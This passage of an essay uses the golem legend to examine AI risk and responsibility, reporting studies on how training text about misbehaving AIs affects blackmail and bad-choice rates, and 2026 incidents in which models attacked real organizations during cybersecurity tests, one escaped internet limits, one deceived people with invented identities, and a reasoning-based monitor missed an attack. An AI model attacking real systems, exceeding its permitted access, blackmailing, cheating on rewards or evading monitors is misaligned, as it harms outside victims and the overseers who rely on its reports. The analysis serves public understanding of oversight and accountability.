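The agents ran on several models, so it would be wrong to imagine them as a single mind with 1,200 bodies. Most of the tens of thousands of agents never joined the board, and METR's report describes one that judged the activity malicious and refused to take part. Someone who thinks of AI as one golem will ask what "it" was trying to do, but there may be no single answer for the whole group.

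METR's account is limited because three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had to leave much of the reading to AI systems they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential details, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions was lost, apart from exceptions noted in the report. The total of 1,200 is approximate, but even if it were off by several hundred, the agents would still have formed a large organized group.

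A golem story could have more than one golem. Yedidiah Weil's sermon of 1780 listed several by different rabbis, and a novelist could put them all in one city and let them leave notes for one another. The story merely leaves out additional golems, but the frame rules them out because a single servant is part of its definition. A writer who wants to use the golem to explain the Hugging Face attack will have to give up the frame, but can keep the golem.

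### Machines that learn from stories about machines

Unlike a golem, a language model has probably processed many retellings of the golem legend, along with *Frankenstein*, the plot of *The Terminator* and much commentary on why AI might turn against people. Some researchers suspect that such texts affect how models behave. If most of the AIs in the training text lie and resist shutdown, a model given the instruction "You are an AI assistant" might do the same. Tice and colleagues, following the researcher Alexander Turner, call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*. Turner says in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* that the idea is still "pretty hypothetical".

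Tice and colleagues tested it by training four versions of the same small model from scratch. The first learned from ordinary web text. The second learned from web text with most text about AI removed, along with unflattering mentions of other intelligent non-human beings. The other two learned from the full web text plus about 1 per cent of artificial documents, including mock research papers, news articles and science fiction. One version's documents described AIs that behaved badly, and the other's described AIs that considered behaving badly and chose not to.

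The researchers then gave each model thousands of situations with two options. In one situation, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The artificial documents covered the situations in one set of questions but not the other, so comparing the two sets shows whether the effect spread beyond what the documents described. The table shows the share of bad choices before any further training.

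| Training text | Situations the documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The frightening documents had a small effect that didn't spread to other situations. A model choosing at random would score 50 per cent, so it is hard to tell whether the model that scored 51 per cent had picked up bad intentions or was close to guessing. But guessing can't explain a fall to 9 per cent, and the documents about well-behaved AIs also worked on questions they didn't cover.

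The difference between the first two rows is better evidence that existing writing about AI makes models worse. But the filter removed novels, news and safety research together, so the result doesn't show that fiction was responsible.

The effects also changed after the researchers trained all four models to be helpful and safe. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still made the bad choice 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on the encouraging documents. Even the model trained on the frightening documents did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for later training to remove. But some of the harm lasted when they added the documents only late in training. They trained each version only once, and choosing between two written options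 is very different from running a company's email.

Anthropic's results come from much larger models. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude most likely learned from science fiction to expect AIs to behave badly. In one test, their model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if it were playing a stock character. They wrote stories about admirable AIs, none specifically about blackmail, and combined them with documents about Claude's constitution. Training on this mixture cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

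This shows that the mixture helped, but not that science fiction had caused the problem, just as aspirin relieving a headache doesn't show that a lack of aspirin caused it. Kutasov and colleagues also say that their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

Text without a plot can also change how a model behaves. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, preliminary work at Anthropic by Hu, Wright and colleagues, found that training on documents that only discussed Claude's tendency to cheat could make it cheat more often or less often. Stories can affect a model even when they aren't about AI. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people asking one another for advice. In 100 of them, someone insults a helpful character, who stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. After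 training, the model gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations in which the user became rude, and in none in which the user stayed polite.

*Story Imprinting* found that characters who resembled the assistant had more influence on the model. When helpful characters had one odd habit and dismissive characters had another, the model picked up the helpful characters' habit in about 50 per cent of conversations and the dismissive characters' in about 10 per cent. The paper didn't test whether this also holds for pretraining. If it does, a silent golem may have little influence on a talkative chatbot. A story about a polite adviser who takes revenge for an insult could do more damage, though literary scholars wouldn't list it as an AI narrative.

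The amount of text matters too. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, 1 per cent of the pretraining text was 5 billion tokens, equivalent to nearly four million thousand-word retellings of the golem legend. That much text about bad AIs raised the share of bad choices by six percentage points, and only in situations the text described. A journalist who opens an article with the story of Rabbi Loew is therefore unlikely to make any model more dangerous.

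People who worry about the effect don't have to stop telling frightening stories, because developers can add better examples. Removing text about AI reduced the share of bad choices to 31 per cent, while keeping that text and adding better examples reduced the share to 9 per cent.

Golem stories are part of the material that training makes a language model from. A golem story can't include this for the same reason that it can't include training. It could include a golem that learns from golem stories after coming to life. That golem might read about the golem of Chelm, learn that golems grow, and start growing. It would still be a golem, so by the test for hidden features, the frame doesn't hide this kind of learning.

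## What does the frame hide about who builds AI and who answers for it?

Millions of people helped make today's language models, while a single maker does everything in the golem frame. Even the people who wrote about golems had a small part, because developers train the models on their stories. The rabbi of the Prague legend is learned and well-meaning, earns nothing from his servant, and can unmake it whenever he thinks best. The people who build AI may be just as learned and well-meaning, but they work for companies with rivals, investors, suppliers and paying customers.

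### When one maker stops

Rabbi Loew can rid Prague of its golem by erasing a letter, but when an AI company stops work, its rivals still have their models. In late September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Within a week, Google had presented a new leading model, as 9to5Google reported in *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026). Google had probably chosen the date long before, and OpenAI's pause did not oblige it to wait.

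Anthropic's policy reflects this problem. In February 2026, the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company in that position might reasonably fear that by pausing it would lose customers without making anyone safer. But at most one company can be far ahead, so all the others can give the same reason for not pausing.

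In an invented example of this difficulty, two companies each decide whether to pause. The numbers show how good each result is for one of them, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| | The rival pauses | The rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| The company pauses | 3 | 1 |
| The company continues | 4 | 2 |

The company does better by continuing, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both continue and get 2, although both would have got 3 by pausing. Now suppose they sign an agreement, an inspector can tell who is breaking it, and whoever breaks it loses 2 points. Continuing then earns 2 if the rival pauses and 0 if it continues, while pausing earns 3 or 1, so both pause.

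The example leaves out a company's fear of causing an accident itself, which can make pausing the better choice whatever its rivals do. This may be why OpenAI has paused without an agreement. It also stopped some of its training for two weeks in the summer, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, the one step it could take alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). But Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had on its own delayed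 a model over safety concerns (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). Anthropic has since repeated that it supports a "coordinated, verifiable approach" to pacing. "Verifiable" is the important word because, in the example, the inspector makes an agreement work.

Money also makes stopping harder. OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors in September, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Investors who pay that price expect the company to sell its models. This doesn't rule out restraint, since news that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra came out at almost the same time. But the company shelved only the release and kept the underlying model to work on, which is far less final than erasing the letter that keeps a golem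 alive.

### Clay that belongs to somebody

The golem's maker uses clay from the Vltava, which costs nothing, and the alphabet, which nobody owns. The ingredients of a language model come from people who might want a say in how those ingredients are used. Authors wrote the text, usually without knowing that a developer would use it. Workers write sample answers and rate the model's replies, factories make the chips, and power stations supply the electricity. The Conversation (2026) quotes the scholar Kate Crawford, who describes AI as made from "natural resources, fuel, human labor" and much else. An author who objects to a company's use of her book would have just as strong a complaint if the model never disobeyed anyone.

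The same article blames a myth that Langdon Winner named "autonomous technology" in 1977, the idea that machines have taken on a life of their own. Like Rehak, the article objects to sentences that present AI as acting by itself. But it was too confident in treating stories about machines acting inexplicably as always made up. Later in 2026, Anthropic looked for the source of one model's bad reasoning and couldn't identify a single root cause.

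### Harm from a machine that obeys

People can also do harm with an AI system that stays under control. The firm Irregular tests models for dangerous abilities before developers release them. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a test of whether a model could help a malicious employee access confidential data in his company's database. A model that helped him would be doing what its user wanted. The developer could switch it off, but only after finding out what the employee was doing.

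Over-reliance and job loss can happen without a runaway machine. A manager who stops checking an assistant's summaries will eventually act on a wrong one, and a translator can lose her clients to a program that works as advertised.

In some golem stories, the user isn't the maker. Rosenberg's golem floods the house while working for Loew's wife, and Isaac Bashevis Singer gave the rabbi's wife a larger part in his novel *The Golem*. As QOSHE's *Digital Golem, Modern Fears* (2026) summarizes the plot, Rabbi Leib makes a clay giant to defend his community against the blood libel. His wife, Genendel, persuades him to have it dig up a treasure to help the poor, and this misuse makes it grow out of control.

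The novel includes a threatened community and a well-meaning person who puts the golem to the wrong use. But Genendel's mistake matters because it makes the golem unmanageable, whereas the malicious employee does his damage with a machine that remains manageable. A reader who learned about misuse from the novel might not think of him.

### Four developers and one tester

In the summer of 2026, four companies admitted that their models had entered other organizations' computer systems during safety tests. Irregular had built the test in each case. StartupCafe's Romanian report, *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*, describes Irregular as a Tel Aviv company with about 35 employees. Models had to break into imaginary companies in a simulation. Irregular's test computers should have had no internet connection, but they did, and some of the models attacked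 real organizations.

The news came out slowly. Anthropic began checking its records on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company found Claude models had entered three organizations' systems, and that it told Irregular and tried to reach the organizations on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular contacted OpenAI about a similar case (OpenAI, 2026). Meta confirmed a case of its own in early August. Google didn't confirm until September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026) points out that this was seven weeks after Anthropic's announcement.

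Other incidents from the same summer are easy to confuse with these. *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* (Griffin and Metz) mentions the Hugging Face attack and then says that incidents at all three companies involved Irregular, but OpenAI says that its Irregular case was separate from the Hugging Face attack. StartupCafe includes a case in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented online identities to deceive real people. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) makes clear that this happened in a test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute deliberately gave models internet access to find out what they could do under permissive conditions.

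The four Irregular cases are weaker evidence about AI in general than four separate failures would be. Mondaq's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds For Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, a legal commentary, had already cautioned that the first two disclosures didn't establish an industry pattern. Constantin thinks one faulty test environment is mostly a matter of managing a supplier.

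Irregular goes further and traces the problem to a single test scenario, in which an imaginary company happened to share its name with a real website. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account. Anthropic's first three incidents arose in three different scenarios, and it later found a fourth, from January. The tests shared the open connection, but the matching name explains only some of the break-ins.

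The table lists the main parties and what they said.

| Party | Its part | What it said |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trained Claude and told it there was no internet access | There was a "misunderstanding" with Irregular; it would fix things "as if the responsibility were ours alone" |
| OpenAI | Trained a model that attacked a real website | The test environment was misconfigured; it would review how it works with outside testers |
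| Meta | Trained Muse Spark 1.1, which entered one outside service | The cause was "a misconfiguration by Irregular"; a full account would follow |
| Google | Trained Gemini | Confirmed that the model had entered three systems |
| Irregular | Built the tests | It had missed the real website through "human oversight", and nobody had meant to leave the internet on |
| The organizations entered | Owned the systems | Two of Anthropic's three had noticed nothing; the companies haven't named them |
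| American officials | Could investigate or make rules | Members of Congress proposed a law on off switches; the White House discussed voluntary tests with developers |

This public record covers the victims least. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports only that Anthropic didn't name them and that two hadn't detected the activity. The officials were also responding to more than Irregular's tests. A group of state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about Hugging Face, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company during security testing*.

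### Which maker must answer?

If the moral is that the maker must answer for the golem, we have to decide who the maker is here. Anthropic trained Claude, but Irregular built the environment where Claude did the damage. Irregular could have rechecked the fictional company's name, and Anthropic could have told Claude which systems were off limits. Either could have tested the connection beforehand or monitored the tests as they ran. Anthropic accepts that several such measures, on both sides, might have prevented the incidents.

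When several people could each have prevented an accident, each can truthfully say that somebody else could have. Meta does this in its statement by naming Irregular as the cause and leaving out what Meta might have checked. Anthropic's wording is more generous, but by saying "as if", the company accepts the job of fixing the problem without conceding that it alone was at fault.

A maker might answer for something by explaining what happened, repairing the damage, paying compensation or accepting a penalty. In this case the explanations were incomplete for weeks. On 7 August, Martin reported that Irregular wouldn't say whether any other clients were affected. According to Constantin, Irregular had told the developers concerned in late July. Irregular says it timed its own report to follow its customers' statements, out of respect for their processes. That was considerate toward Google, but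 anyone trying to judge the scale of the problem had to wait until September.

Less is known about compensation and penalties. Martin asked Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic whether the affected organizations were considering legal action and whether the police had been in touch. None of the four answered.

The arrangement also gives the tester mixed incentives. Irregular's customers are developers, who have a reason to hurry because their rivals are releasing models too. If Irregular wants repeat business, it has a reason not to delay their releases. It usually has 48 to 72 hours to finish an evaluation. The firm doesn't blame the deadline for the open connection, and there is no evidence that it went easy on any customer. A golem story with one rabbi leaves out this pressure because nobody checks his golem before he uses it.

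### The story as a lesson in delegation

Defenders of the golem comparison can reply that the story was always about responsibility. Radanliev (2026) makes the most detailed version of this argument in *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence*. He asks the same questions about the golem, the bronze giant Talos of Greek myth and some early machines: what authority people gave the artificial agent, how they could stop it, and who was responsible when it failed.

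In Radanliev's reading, the golem acts for a particular community, for a narrow purpose and on its maker's instructions. He likens removing the *shem*, the name of God in its mouth, to shutting down a machine. When the golem does damage, the blame falls on its creator. He concludes that the ethical risk in AI comes from people shedding their responsibility, not from machine autonomy.

Radanliev admits that the legend makes assigning responsibility look easier than it is. Rabbi Loew is the golem's sole creator, whereas an AI system involves engineers, data curators, executives, procurement officers, regulators and users. When nobody has settled what each of them must answer for, no one ends up responsible. Radanliev therefore calls for institutions that keep decisions traceable to particular people and hold those people liable.

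This describes the Irregular affair well. Anthropic and Irregular each seem to have relied on the other to check the connection, and no machine was responsible for that. But the argument about risk is weaker than the one about responsibility. The Claude models behaved differently from one another when they met signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognized that it was attacking a real company and continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but convinced itself otherwise. A third model, which Anthropic uses for research, eventually stopped.

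Anthropic at first treated the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It later withdrew this explanation and now says that the models interpreted the evidence in ways that suited the task and were reckless about harm. It also says that it relied too heavily on what the models wrote.

Anthropic then rebuilt Mythos 5's situation as an actual simulation and tested other models in it. Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful in roughly 80 per cent of attempts, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. Anthropic is unsure how far these figures apply outside a simulation. It also thinks the research model may have stopped by luck, since the model usually continued when Anthropic reran the test from earlier points.

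If the same mistake by people is much more dangerous with one model than with another, some of the risk lies in how the model behaves. Mondaq's *The Containment Failure We Warned About Just Happened Again*, another legal commentary, places the risk in the environment rather than the model, and the same evidence counts against it. Radanliev could reply that people trained the models and chose to use them. That is true and a good reason to hold those people responsible, but they can reduce the danger only if they also find out what is wrong with the model.

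Radanliev also finds more accountability in the legend than most versions contain. In Kohn's novel, the rabbi calms the golem and the congregation goes back to its prayers. Elijah of Chelm dies under his golem, which could count as a punishment, but no court imposes it. The rabbi usually knows that he has to stop the golem, but the storytellers seldom ask what he owes the neighbors.

### Does the story hide institutions?

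A novelist could give Prague a council that licenses golems, a lender who paid for the clay, and a neighbor who sues over her broken wall, and the result would still be a golem story. Jewish tradition offers a starting point, since Jacob Emden and his father discussed a golem's status under religious law. Because a writer could add institutions, the story merely omits them. The golem frame hides them, because it no longer fits once there is a second maker or an outside inspector.

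Some readers bring institutions into the golem story on their own. The blog post that QOSHE reproduces says the story is about creating power without the "moral and communal structures to govern it". Moskovitz likewise used the golem to discuss shareholders and users. But both writers evidently knew that such structures mattered before they turned to the legend. A reader who doesn't know this is more likely to replace "Rabbi Loew" with "OpenAI" and change nothing else, which leaves out Irregular, the authors, the investors and the rival companies.

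How people read the golem story can affect which policies seem sensible to them. Someone who pictures the lone rabbi will probably want a better off switch. Republicans and Democrats in Congress have proposed one in the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the ability to stop, limit or suspend their models, according to StartupCafe. Someone who reads the story as a lesson in delegation will ask for audits, liability and agreements between companies. The two approaches are compatible, and Radanliev wants both clear responsibility and a reliable way to shut a system down.

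An off switch is useful to someone who knows there is a problem. In AISI's test, security staff noticed unusual data transfers on the fourth day and contained the activity within roughly an hour, according to OpenAI. In Irregular's tests, the people in charge could have stopped the models too. The runs that went wrong at Anthropic each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, which left plenty of time to step in, but nobody noticed. The earliest was in January, and Anthropic found it in August.

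An audit before the tests might have caught the open connection, and live monitoring might have caught the attacks, but neither is simple. Irregular says that such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, and that ordinary security software is little help because a test of hacking is full of suspicious activity. Anthropic tried a new monitor that judges a model partly by its written reasoning, but it missed the Mythos 5 attack because that reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real.

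Outside investigators can check for failures like this if they get enough access. Anthropic has agreed to let METR examine its four incidents for at least eight weeks, read transcripts from outside the period in question and talk to employees about confidential matters. That is much more than a tester can do in 72 hours. But the agreement is voluntary and covers only one developer.

Liability would give the other companies a reason to look for such problems before someone is hurt. Lawmakers would have to decide how to split it. A tester has less reason to check its connections if only the developer pays. If only the tester pays, a developer can shift the risk to a firm with 35 employees that may not be able to cover the damage. If both were liable to the victim and settled the shares between themselves, the victim would at least not have to work out which company was responsible in the way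 the rabbi is in the golem story.
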